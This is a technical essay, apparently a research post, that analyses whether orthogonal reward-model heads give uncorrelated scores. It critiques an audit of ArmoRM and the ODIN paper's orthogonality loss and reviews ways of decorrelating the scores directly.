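The audit reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but none of these is among the 19 attributes that Wang and colleagues list in ArmoRM's model card. The audit may use its own names for the rows of the head matrix, possibly in the wrong order. Misnaming the heads wouldn't change the mean correlation, the count of 25 or the R². The names helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity are probably right, since they match the first five attributes on the model card and the verbosity head does very well on a test of verbosity. The audit also finds that safety, honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness form a single cluster, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, but this is hard to interpret until someone checks which rows these are.

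### How close to orthogonal are the heads?

The audit doesn't define its orthogonality gap, so 0.038 could be an average of the cosines, of their absolute values or of their squares. The other figures allow a rough check. The fitted line in *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* is

$$\text{score correlation} = 1.213 \times \text{weight cosine} + 0.273 .$$

Write $x$ for the cosine and $y$ for the score correlation, with bars for averages over the 171 pairs. In a regression with one predictor, $R^2 = 1.213^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$, so an R² of 0.28 means that $\mathrm{Var}(x) \approx 0.19\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$. The average of $|y|$ is 0.454, so the average of $y^2$ is at least $0.454^2 \approx 0.206$. The line also passes through the averages, so $\bar y = 1.213\,\bar x + 0.273$. Putting these together gives

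$$\overline{x^2} \;\geq\; \bar x^2 + 0.19\,\big(0.206 - (1.213\,\bar x + 0.273)^2\big).$$

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of about 0.0195 when $\bar x$ is about 0.09. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least about 0.14, which corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees.

That is close to a right angle, but the cosine is about nine times the 0.016 expected for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. With all heads scaled to length 1, the soft constraint $\lVert WW^\top - I \rVert_F^2$ would be at least 6.7 for ArmoRM, compared with 0.08 for random heads, so there is overlap for an orthogonality penalty to reduce.

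Some pairs may also be far from orthogonal despite the low average. If 0.038 is the mean absolute cosine, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of 0.56 or more, because the mean square would otherwise be smaller than the regression implies. If 0.038 is the mean squared cosine, the root-mean-square is 0.19 and the angles could be more even. Publishing all 171 cosines would show which is the case.

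### What the R² measures

The R² of 0.28 measures only how well a straight line predicts the score correlation of a pair of heads from the pair's cosine. It doesn't support the author's interpretation that geometry explains only 28% of the correlation between heads and the backbone explains the rest. Each score correlation depends on the weights and the feature covariance together, so it can't be divided between them.

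R² can be low even if the heads have collapsed. Suppose every pair of heads had a cosine and a score correlation of about 0.9, with small, unrelated variations in each. R² would be near zero even though all the heads pointed in nearly the same direction. If the features were whitened instead, each cosine would equal the Pearson correlation between the scores, and R² would be 1 however close to orthogonal the heads were.

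The fitted line's intercept is more informative, since it gives the average score correlation of two orthogonal heads, about 0.27. One would expect this if the features have unequal variances and the heads tend to agree about the directions with the most variance. The intercept doesn't predict the effect of forcing the heads to be orthogonal, because that would change the weights, and with a frozen backbone the effect depends on how they change. The line also can't hold for closely aligned heads, since it reaches a correlation of 1 at a cosine of 0.6.

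Cleaner data could fix a collapsed head matrix in a model like ArmoRM, so the claim that it couldn't is also wrong. ArmoRM's heads come from linear regression, so their weights depend on how the ratings covary with the features. Ratings that distinguished two attributes better would give different weight vectors, even without an orthogonality term in the loss.

### How nearly orthogonal heads can give correlated scores

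Another part of the audit contains useful evidence about the features. Before training some classifiers, the author used principal component analysis to reduce the 4,096 features to 50 dimensions, which kept 79.8% of the variance. This limits the effective number of dimensions, $d_{\text{eff}}$, to at most $50/0.798^2$, or about 79. The score correlations of random heads would then have a standard deviation of at least 0.11, seven times that of their cosines. (With only 1,600 responses, the analysis probably makes the variance look somewhat more concentrated than it is.)

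The classifiers predicted whether a response would score above or below a head's median. Their accuracy ranged from 73.8% for the depth head to 92.3% for engagement. These accuracies are more useful as a measure of how much each head relies on the 50 main directions than as a sign that the model learned something real for each head, which is how the author interprets them. A score is a linear function of the features by construction, so a classifier could predict the scores of a head with random weights too. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 50 directions account for about 94% of the variance in the engagement score and about 46% in the depth score.

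Heads can share these high-variance directions and still be almost orthogonal. Suppose three uncorrelated features have variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, and two heads have weights $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$. Their cosine is only 0.1, because most of each vector's length comes from a weight that is zero in the other head. But those weights apply to features that hardly vary, so the two scores each have variance 1.09, with a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 0.92.

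Ordinary regression may produce weights like these by accident. Each of the five HelpSteer heads has 4,096 weights, which Wang and colleagues fitted to about 35,000 rated responses. Regression estimates the weights on low-variance features least precisely, so with little regularisation those weights can be large and mostly noise. Heads trained on different datasets would have largely independent noise, which would push the cosines between them towards zero without much effect on their scores. In that case, near-orthogonality wouldn't mean that the model had separated the attributes.

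One could test this explanation. Heads trained on the same responses also share much of the annotators' noise, so the 30 pairs from the same dataset should have larger cosines than the other 141.

### Did pretraining cause the correlation?

The audit suggests that the correlation comes from the pretraining of Llama 3, the language model underneath ArmoRM, because safety and helpfulness almost always went together in the pretraining data and the model never learned to separate them. It presents this as the simplest interpretation, but still a hypothesis. But it also states that reward-model training didn't introduce the correlation, and the audit had no way of showing that.

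ArmoRM's backbone came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, rather than directly from pretraining. Preference training strengthens features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, whatever the reason for the preference. It could have increased the variance along a general "good response" direction, which would raise the correlation between any heads that used that direction. The audit covered only the final model, so its results don't show whether such an effect came from preference training or pretraining.

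The ratings could also be responsible, since accurate heads reproduce the correlation in their labels on any backbone.

One could separate these causes by fitting the same 19 heads to the same ratings on several frozen backbones, such as the pretrained Llama 3, its instruction-tuned version and FsfairX. If the score correlations were much higher on FsfairX, preference training would be a likely cause. If they were similar across the backbones, the ratings would be a better explanation than anything specific to one backbone.

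Another test takes less compute. Wang and colleagues froze the backbone, so FsfairX's original preference head reads the same feature vectors as ArmoRM's 19 heads. One could subtract the part of each of the 19 scores that the FsfairX score predicts, then correlate the remainders. A large drop in correlation would show that the heads mostly share a general preference score, but not whether that score came from pretraining or preference training.

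### Are the scores more correlated than the labels?

The HelpSteer ratings used to train ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness heads correlate at 0.85, and the audit found a score correlation of 0.943. This looks like excess correlation, but the two figures come from different responses and the audit used ranks. (The correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2 is closer, but ArmoRM didn't train on those ratings.)

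The increase could also come from noise in the ratings. Suppose the features explain half of the variance in each rating. The scores would then correlate at 0.943 if the unexplained parts of the ratings correlated at about 0.76. If the unexplained parts correlated at 0.85, as the ratings do, the scores would also correlate at 0.85, and if they correlated at 0.70, the scores would correlate perfectly. A small drop in the correlation between the unexplained parts, from 0.85 to 0.76, could therefore account for the whole increase.

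People rate helpfulness and verbosity much more independently than they rate helpfulness and correctness, so a score correlation of 0.7 between the helpfulness and verbosity heads would be much harder to justify than the 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness.

UltraFeedback supplied the labels for five other heads: overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 gave all five ratings, so any generosity or strictness towards a whole response would make them more correlated. Wang and colleagues also note that developers convert these ratings into preferences using either the overall score or the average of the other four, which would matter little if the two usually agreed. The label correlations are easy to compute from the public ratings, and it would be useful to compare them with the correlations between ArmoRM's scores on the same responses.

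### A test on pairs that differ in one attribute

Correlated heads might still tell attributes apart when a comparison depends on only one of them. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* tests this on pairs of HelpSteer2 responses whose ratings differ by at least 2 points on one attribute and by at most 1 point on each of the others. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the matching head ranked correctly.

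| Attribute | hh-rlhf pairs | HelpSteer2, overall quality | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 60.5 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 57.8 | 95.0 |

The verbosity and complexity heads improved greatly on the targeted pairs, although complexity had only 35 pairs. The helpfulness and correctness heads hardly improved. This fits the label correlations, since annotators rate verbosity almost independently of helpfulness but give helpfulness and correctness nearly the same ratings.

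On the 200 pairs that targeted helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time. The heads labelled safety, instruction-following and harmlessness were each right 71% of the time, and the one labelled engagement 72%. The author takes this as evidence that the backbone mixes the attributes even under controlled conditions.

However, the difference of 4 percentage points is small, at 8 pairs out of 200. If two heads disagreed on 40 pairs, a 24–16 split would produce that gap, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time. The engagement head was also the best of many compared, so its lead is more likely to be partly luck.

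The targeted pairs are also unusual, because HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings are so similar that two responses seldom differ by 2 points on helpfulness but hardly at all on correctness. Many of the selected pairs will be ones where annotators happened to give an odd rating, which no head could predict. The five matching heads were also trained on HelpSteer2's predecessor, which uses the same five attributes, although the post calls HelpSteer2 an independent dataset.

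The hh-rlhf results need even more caution. In the post's summary, the author counts only one of the 19 heads as predicting human choices better than chance on this dataset, because the criterion was an accuracy of at least 65%. With 800 pairs, however, the accuracies of 61.3% for depth, 59.9% for truthfulness and 56.8% for honesty are also clearly above chance. The helpfulness head's accuracy of 42.9% is clearly below chance, possibly because people chose many of these responses for being harmless rather than helpful. The author used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample, so the mix of pairs depends on the order of the file. The score correlations came from the same responses and could change on a more typical set.

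### Why reward-lens found larger cosines

In April 2026, Nadaf reported much larger cosines for ArmoRM, ranging from 0.341 to 0.954 between directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model with one head, they ranged from 0.534 to 0.917. Nadaf concluded that no pair was orthogonal in either model.

These are probably not angles between heads. The reward-lens library can find an attribute's direction in two ways. For a model like ArmoRM, it can use the rows of the head matrix. For any model, it can take pairs of responses that differ in the attribute and average the better response's feature vector minus the worse one's. Nadaf doesn't specify which method produced the ArmoRM figures, but compares ArmoRM with Skywork as if the method were the same. Skywork has only one head, so its four directions must come from differences between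 responses.

Average differences between responses can point in similar directions even when the heads are orthogonal. If the features are normally distributed and the pairs differ in the score of head $w_i$, the average difference points along $\Sigma w_i$. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ stretches the vector along the directions in which the features vary most. The cosine between two such directions therefore depends on $w_i^\top \Sigma^2 w_j$, so it gives high-variance directions even more influence than the score correlation does. For the earlier example of two features with variances 9 and 1, and heads $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the three measures are very different:

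| Measure | Depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | $w_i^\top w_j$ | 0 |
| Score correlation | $w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j$ | 0.80 |
| Cosine between average differences | $w_i^\top \Sigma^2 w_j$ | 0.98 |

Large cosines in reward-lens are therefore compatible with small cosines in the audit. The two kinds of direction can be very different. Nadaf also measured a cosine of only 0.080 between the library's helpfulness direction, which was found from differences between responses, and the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads.

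The angles also depend on the choice of response pairs. If the better response in a "safety" pair is also clearer and more accurate, the safety direction will include those qualities, and so will the directions for other attributes. The angles can also change because the library takes its differences from the output of the last transformer layer, whereas ArmoRM's heads take the features after a final normalisation as input.

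### Repeating the measurement

Anyone can repeat the weight measurement without a graphics card, because it uses only the 19 × 4,096 matrix in ArmoRM's *regression_layer*. Dividing each row by its length and then multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives the cosine between every pair of rows. The reward-lens library can also compute these cosines directly from the rows. A good report would name the rows using the list in the model card, give the largest cosines as well as the average, and show the 30 pairs of heads that share a training dataset separately from the other pairs.

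Measuring the correlations between scores requires running the 8-billion-parameter backbone. The model card by Wang and colleagues includes code that returns all 19 scores for a response, and an example for checking the set-up. In that example, the response is a list of synonyms for "beautiful", and the model predicts HelpSteer ratings of 2.78, 2.86, 3.48, 1.38 and 1.30, compared with actual ratings of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. The correlations should be calculated from the raw scores, before the verbosity adjustment.

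Rounding could affect the results. The example code runs the model in bfloat16, which represents scores between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of about 0.004. Nadaf found that ArmoRM's overall reward differed by an average of 0.02 to 0.10 between preferred and rejected responses, so a single step could be a noticeable part of the difference. Saving the feature vectors and computing $Wh$ in 32-bit precision avoids adding more rounding error at the last step.

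The saved features also make it possible to run the checks missing from the audit:

1. Correlate the *differences* in score between two responses to the same prompt. The audit pooled responses to hundreds of prompts, so some of its correlation may reflect differences between prompts.
2. Score the same responses with 19 random weight vectors. Their correlations show how much comes from the features alone.
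3. Score HelpSteer and UltraFeedback responses that weren't used to fit the heads, then compare the score correlations with the label correlations on those responses.
4. Make the heads orthogonal with the polar factor, rescore the responses, and record both the correlations and the accuracy on the ratings. This tests directly what the audit tried to infer from R².

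## What happened when an orthogonality loss was added to a reward model?

In ODIN, the clearest published test, Chen and colleagues found that adding an orthogonality loss made little measurable difference. A different loss, which penalises the correlation between the quality score and response length, had already cut that correlation from 0.451 to −0.05. Adding the orthogonality loss moved it to −0.03, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. They also report better policies with the orthogonality loss, but only in a plot. They don't report the correlation between the two heads' scores, so their experiment doesn't directly show whether orthogonal weights decorrelate heads.

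### Two heads and three losses

*ODIN* starts from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues added two heads with random starting weights, one for quality and one for length. They trained the whole network on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Where a prompt had $k$ ranked responses, they used all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which gave 22,065 training examples.

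The first loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores, $r_Q + r_L$. This sum equals $(w_Q + w_L)\cdot h$, so the ranking loss depends only on the sum of the weight vectors and not on how the two heads divide it. The second loss determines the division, using the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between each score and the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}).$$

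It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. The third loss is the absolute inner product of the weight vectors. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(\text{preferred}) + \mathcal{L}_L(\text{rejected})\big] + \lambda_O\,|w_Q \cdot w_L| ,$$

with both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ set to 1. The code computes the correlations within each training batch, separately for preferred and rejected responses. The team applies weight normalisation to both heads and uses only $r_Q$ for reinforcement learning.

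### Effects on the reward model

Chen and colleagues compared three reward models on held-out OpenAssistant pairs. Preferred responses were the longer ones in 66% of these pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Correlation loss only | Correlation and orthogonality losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Spearman correlation with length | 0.338 | −0.05 | 0.006 |
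| Kendall correlation with length | 0.422 | −0.04 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs (%) | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Accuracy, preferred response longer (%) | 86.8 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Accuracy, preferred response shorter (%) | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

(The Spearman and Kendall columns may be swapped in the paper. Both measure agreement between rankings, but Kendall's is usually the smaller. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.451, one would expect about 0.43 for Spearman and 0.30 for Kendall. Swapping them wouldn't change the conclusions.)

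The correlation loss accounts for about 95% of the fall in the size of the Pearson correlation. The ordinary model is 47.5 points more accurate when the preferred response is longer than when it is shorter. The correlation loss reduces this gap to 38.5 points, and the orthogonality loss reduces it to 37.0.

The orthogonality loss looks somewhat better on the rank correlations, which it brings to within 0.01 of zero, but the whole drop in accuracy also appears when this loss is added. Chen and colleagues call the drop insignificant considering how much the correlation with length fell. That is fair for ODIN as a whole, but the correlation loss alone achieved nearly all of that fall with no drop in accuracy.

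### Limits of the ablation

The differences between the last two columns could be noise. *ODIN* doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds, confidence intervals, or the number of test pairs. If there were 1,000 pairs (2,000 responses), a model whose true correlation with length was zero would usually have a measured correlation between −0.04 and 0.04, and the drop in accuracy would amount to nine pairs. The team also tried three learning rates and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, so the two versions of ODIN may have used different learning rates.

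There was no version with the orthogonality loss alone. The algebra suggests it would have done badly, because without the correlation loss nothing determines which head handles length. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variance 1, one for quality and one for length, and the ranking loss favours heads whose weights sum to $(1, 1)$. Ideally, the quality head gets $(1, 0)$ and the length head gets $(0, 1)$. These vectors are orthogonal, but so are $(1.2, 0.6)$ and $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which have the same sum and give a "quality" score that correlates with length at 0.45. Swapping the two ideal heads also satisfies the constraint, but the "quality" head then measures only length.

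The orthogonality loss may not have changed the angle between the heads much. The two heads start with random weights, so they are almost orthogonal before training. Training may have pushed them together, but the paper doesn't give the final cosine with or without the loss. If the heads stayed close to orthogonal without it, the comparison mostly measures the side effects of adding another term to the gradient.

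The correlation between the two heads' scores is also missing. One can put limits on it if the length head's accuracy is known. If $q$ is the quality score's correlation with length and $s$ is the length score's, then

$$qs - \sqrt{(1-q^2)(1-s^2)} \;\le\; \rho(r_Q, r_L) \;\le\; qs + \sqrt{(1-q^2)(1-s^2)} .$$

With $q = -0.03$ and $s = 0.95$, the two heads' scores could correlate anywhere between −0.34 and 0.28. With $s = 0.99$, the range narrows to between −0.17 and 0.11. Chen and colleagues don't report $s$, but they point out that the two scores would be uncorrelated if the correlation loss reached its minimum of −1, since the length score would then correlate perfectly with length. In that case the correlation loss would have decorrelated the heads without the orthogonality loss.

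A more informative experiment would train models with both losses, each loss alone, and neither, using several seeds for each combination. For every model, it would measure the weight cosine, the correlation between the heads' scores, and each head's correlation with length. This would take fairly little compute, since each run needs only about 22,000 training examples and no reinforcement learning.

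### The reasons for adding it

*ODIN* (Chen et al.) relies on orthogonality only in combination with the ranking and correlation losses. It argues that those losses will make the backbone represent quality and length along the two weight vectors, so if the vectors are orthogonal, the two kinds of information will end up in orthogonal subspaces of the features. The paper adds the orthogonality loss because perfect decorrelation is hard to achieve with small batches, and because the reward model has to work on unfamiliar responses during reinforcement learning.

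A correlation measured on a batch of 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.09, so even a perfectly decorrelated quality head would show an average absolute correlation of about 0.07 per batch. The correlation loss therefore keeps making noisy corrections after the head is decorrelated. The orthogonality loss depends only on the weights, so it has no sampling noise.

An orthogonality loss could also help with features that hardly vary in the training data. Suppose a reward model has three features, for quality, length and something rare, such as an unusual text format. If the rare feature is constant during training, the heads $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ give uncorrelated scores, so the correlation loss has nothing to penalize. But if the policy later varies the rare feature as much as the other two, the scores will correlate at 0.5. The cosine between the heads' weights is 0.5 from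 the start, so an orthogonality loss would penalize the shared weight before the scores became correlated.

That is probably the best argument for the extra loss, but it doesn't guarantee anything. The heads could become orthogonal by taking opposite weights on another feature, and orthogonal subspaces can still contain correlated information. One could test the argument by measuring how strongly each version's quality score correlates with length on responses the policy writes late in training. The correlations in the table come from OpenAssistant responses instead.

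### A remaining preference for longer responses

ODIN's quality head still usually prefers the longer of two responses. The accuracies in the table imply that the full model picks the longer response in 82.4% of the pairs where people preferred it and 54.6% of the pairs where they didn't. These groups make up 66% and 34% of the pairs, so the model picks the longer response 73% of the time overall, compared with 74% for the correlation loss alone and 78% for the ordinary reward model. A model that was right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to length, would pick the longer response in only about 56% of pairs.

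The reported correlation with length appears to pool responses to different prompts, so it can be about zero even when the reward model favors longer responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens, with scores of 1 and 2, and another has responses of 500 and 600 tokens, with scores of 0.75 and 1.75. Across all four responses, length and score have zero correlation, but the longer response to each prompt scores higher. A reward model can produce this pattern by giving slightly lower scores to every response to a prompt that calls for long answers.

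Such offsets don't affect the ranking loss or which response to a given prompt scores highest. A policy could therefore still gain reward by writing more. Some of that extra reward may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better, but the near-zero correlation doesn't show that length has no effect on the quality head's score.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they re-tested a different length correction on five reward models. The correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended questions. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for four of the models, and for three of those four it was stronger than before.

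### Effects on the trained policies

Chen and colleagues trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and a simpler one called ReMax, on 7,494 prompts. GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses with Vicuna-7B's on 300 open-ended prompts. The win score in *ODIN* is

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}} ,$$

so 50 means that the policy did as well as Vicuna.

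GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the team plotted win score against average length and compared the best scores at each length. At 210 tokens or more, ODIN's policies scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary policies had a larger search over settings, including runs with a length penalty or a cap on the reward. This is reasonably good evidence for ODIN as a whole.

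The evidence for the orthogonality loss is weaker. A separate plot compares policies trained with and without it for both algorithms, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it leads to "even better RL policies". They give no figures for the difference. Sampling error alone could be substantial. For example, a policy that won on 50% of 300 prompts and lost on 30% would have a win score of 70 with a standard error of about 5. Comparing only the best policies at each length also favours whichever version had more runs, and they don't report how many each had.

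The human study doesn't settle the question because it didn't compare the two versions. Eight college students compared responses from ODIN's policies with responses from policies trained using an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The team matched the policies by average length, at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO. The students preferred ODIN's policies in all five comparisons, most clearly at 260 tokens. Each comparison used a sample of 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per response pair. (At 90 ratings per student, the total would be 720, but five full comparisons would need 900, so some probably used fewer prompts.)

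The differences on standard benchmarks were small. At an average length of 230 tokens, ODIN's policy scored 34.64% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, compared with 33.90% for an ordinary policy and 32.68% for Vicuna. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were almost identical. The paper states that ODIN's policies could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary policy scored higher on MMLU (49.96% to 49.87%) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (37.55% to 37.10%).

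### Later comparisons with ODIN

Later results are mixed. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, compared ODIN with an ordinary reward model and with their own method, FiMi-RM, which learns a curve relating length to reward. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They used each one to pick the best of eight responses and to label preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without reinforcement learning. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

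| Use of the reward model | Ordinary | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, Qwen | 68.25 (148) | 71.38 (115) | 72.59 (125) |
| Best of eight, Gemma | 62.91 (179) | 63.46 (168) | 66.68 (123) |
| DPO, Qwen | 58.56 (254) | 58.91 (244) | 62.17 (174) |
| DPO, Gemma | 57.35 (267) | 57.96 (214) | 59.47 (189) |

ODIN beat the ordinary reward model in all four settings and led to shorter responses, but in three of the settings the win rate rose by less than one point. These results come from researchers proposing a rival method, who had less reason to tune ODIN carefully.

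ODIN again reduced the length bias without removing it. With Gemma, the ordinary model was 33 points more accurate on pairs where the preferred response was longer than on pairs where it was shorter. The gap was 20 points for ODIN and under 3 for FiMi-RM. Zhao and colleagues attribute ODIN's weakness to its assumption that reward varies linearly with length. In a reward model they examined, reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, sometimes falling slightly. Pooling responses to different prompts when computing the correlation could also leave a gap like this, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

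Lamparth and colleagues report that two attempts to reproduce ODIN found no improvement. In 2025, Bu and colleagues trained it on WebGPT comparisons, and a GPT-4o judge preferred ODIN's policy on 28% of prompts and an ordinary policy on 31%. This may understate ODIN's performance, because the comparison matched the policies by training step rather than by length, and ODIN's responses were shorter (206 tokens compared with 261). In 2026, Kim and colleagues (a different Kim from the author of the mixture-of-experts study) obtained a length-adjusted win rate of 12.19% with ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 18.97% for an ordinary reward model. But ODIN's policy also did worse than the model it started from, which scored 16.97%, so the training run may have failed.

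These comparisons all test ODIN as a whole, so none isolates the effect of the orthogonality loss. They also don't show whether ODIN's policies replaced length with some other bias. Lamparth and colleagues saw this happen with a simple length penalty. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy expressed more confidence in its answers and its accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Nobody appears to have run the same checks on ODIN.

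### Extensions and related reward models

Bu and colleagues also built an extension called ALBM. Like ODIN, it has two heads, but it adds the length score back instead of discarding it, because some prompts call for long answers. The weight on the length score depends on the prompt. In a single run reported by Lamparth and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge preferred ALBM's policy on 37% of prompts and an ordinary policy on 28%. ALBM's responses were 228 tokens long, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses ALBM, not ODIN, among its main baselines for length bias.

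A model can learn a length score and discard it without any constraint on the angle between heads. In an earlier method, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a small separate network to absorb the length bias while a larger one learned the rest, then used only the larger one for reinforcement learning. The two networks have different features, so the angle between their weights has no meaning. Lamparth and colleagues report that human judges still preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one, scoring it 57% with ties counted as half, and that its responses were shorter in all six configurations.

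No other well-known reward model seems to use an orthogonality loss between its heads, though less prominent ones may. There is also little theory to make up for the lack of experiments. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) discusses ODIN and several other ways to reduce bias in reward models, and notes that such methods typically lack rigorous guarantees.

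## Which methods act on the correlation between scores directly?

Developers can measure the correlation between scores and change it directly, instead of changing the angles between weight vectors. They can do this through the training loss, the choice of heads, the weights of a trained head, or the rule that combines the scores. Most of these methods can bring a correlation to zero on a given set of responses, but the correlation can return when reinforcement learning changes the policy's responses.

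### Penalising covariance in each batch

The soft orthogonality constraint penalises squared dot products between weight vectors. Replacing each dot product with a covariance gives a penalty on the scores:

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)^2 = \sum_{i \neq j} \big(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j\big)^2 .$$

DeCov applies half of this sum to a network's hidden activations to reduce overfitting. VICReg and Barlow Twins, two 2021 methods for learning image features without labels, use similar terms. VICReg penalises squared covariances between outputs and adds a term that keeps each output's standard deviation above a threshold. Without this added term, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking its outputs. Barlow Twins feeds the network two distorted copies of each image. It pushes the correlation between matching outputs for the two copies towards 1 and all other correlations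 towards 0.

For reward heads, the gradient of $R_{\text{cov}}$ with respect to $w_i$ is $4\sum_{j \neq i}(w_i^\top \Sigma w_j)\,\Sigma w_j$, which is the orthogonality penalty's gradient with $\Sigma$ inserted twice. In the earlier example, the features have variances 9 and 1, and the heads $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ produce scores that correlate at 0.8. The heads are already orthogonal, so the orthogonality penalty has zero gradient. The covariance penalty pushes the first head away from $(9,-1)$, which mainly reduces its weight on the high-variance feature that both heads share. A trainable backbone can't lower the covariance penalty just by changing coordinates, because the scores would stay the same.

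ODIN's correlation loss is the best evidence that a correlation penalty can work on a reward model, although it penalizes correlation with response length instead of with another head. It removed nearly all of the measured correlation with no loss of accuracy. Length is an easy case because people's preferences depend on it only partly. Zero correlation is a poor target for helpfulness and correctness, whose ratings correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2. A more sensible penalty would be $\sum_{i \neq j}(\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ij}^{\text{label}})^2$, which penalizes only the difference between the score correlation and the label correlation. For ArmoRM, developers could compute this only for the 30 pairs of heads that share a dataset.

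The noise in batch estimates also adds up over many heads. In a batch of 128 responses, the 171 pairs of ArmoRM heads would contribute about 1.35 to a sum of squared correlations even if every true correlation were zero. Averaging the covariance over many batches reduces the noise. With a frozen backbone and saved features, developers can compute the covariance over the whole dataset.

### Whitening the features or the scores

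Whitening replaces each feature vector $h$ with $\tilde h = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$, whose covariance is the identity matrix. An orthogonal parametrisation of heads on whitened features would therefore make their scores uncorrelated, at least on the responses used to estimate $\Sigma$.

With 4,096 features, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and many directions have hardly any variance. Whitening multiplies a direction with variance 0.0001 by 100, along with any noise in it. Developers usually limit this amplification by adding a small constant to every variance, which leaves some correlation.

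A model with 19 heads doesn't need all this. Developers can whiten the scores instead, replacing the score vector $r$ with $C^{-1/2}r$, where $C$ is the 19 × 19 score covariance. This matrix has only 190 distinct entries. For two scores with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.94, the result is

$$\tilde r_1 = 2.40\,r_1 - 1.68\,r_2, \qquad \tilde r_2 = 2.40\,r_2 - 1.68\,r_1 .$$

The new scores are uncorrelated, and each correlates with its old version at 0.82. But suppose $r_1$ is helpfulness and $r_2$ is correctness. Of two responses with the same old helpfulness score, the less correct one now gets the higher helpfulness score. A policy trained on $\tilde r_1$ alone would earn reward for mistakes. Adding the two new scores with equal weight cancels this effect, but gives the same ranking as adding the old ones.

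A covariance penalty stops acting when reward-model training ends, and a whitening matrix stays fixed unless someone recomputes it. Suppose developers whiten uncorrelated features with variances 9 and 1 and choose heads equal to $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ in the original coordinates. Their scores have covariance $9 - 9 = 0$. If the policy's responses reduce the first variance from 9 to 4, the scores correlate at $-5/13$, or about −0.38. Developers could re-estimate $C$ on fresh responses from the policy, which takes no new ratings. But each update changes the meaning of the scores, so the policy would be optimizing a reward that changes during training.

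### Heads from a principal component analysis

Decomposed Reward Models get uncorrelated heads without whitening. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start from pairs of responses and subtract the rejected response's feature vector from the preferred one's, giving $z = h^+ - h^-$. They then use the eigenvectors of $M = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ as heads. Since $M$ is symmetric, its eigenvectors can be chosen to be orthonormal, and for any two of them

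$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_i \cdot z)(w_j \cdot z)\big] = w_i^\top M w_j = \lambda_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j) = 0 .$$

Luo and colleagues centre the data so that the average of $z$ is zero, which makes the left-hand side the covariance between the two heads' score differences. The heads are therefore both orthogonal and uncorrelated on the fitted pairs. This guarantee covers differences between responses to the same prompt, which determine how the responses are ranked, but scores pooled over many prompts can still correlate.

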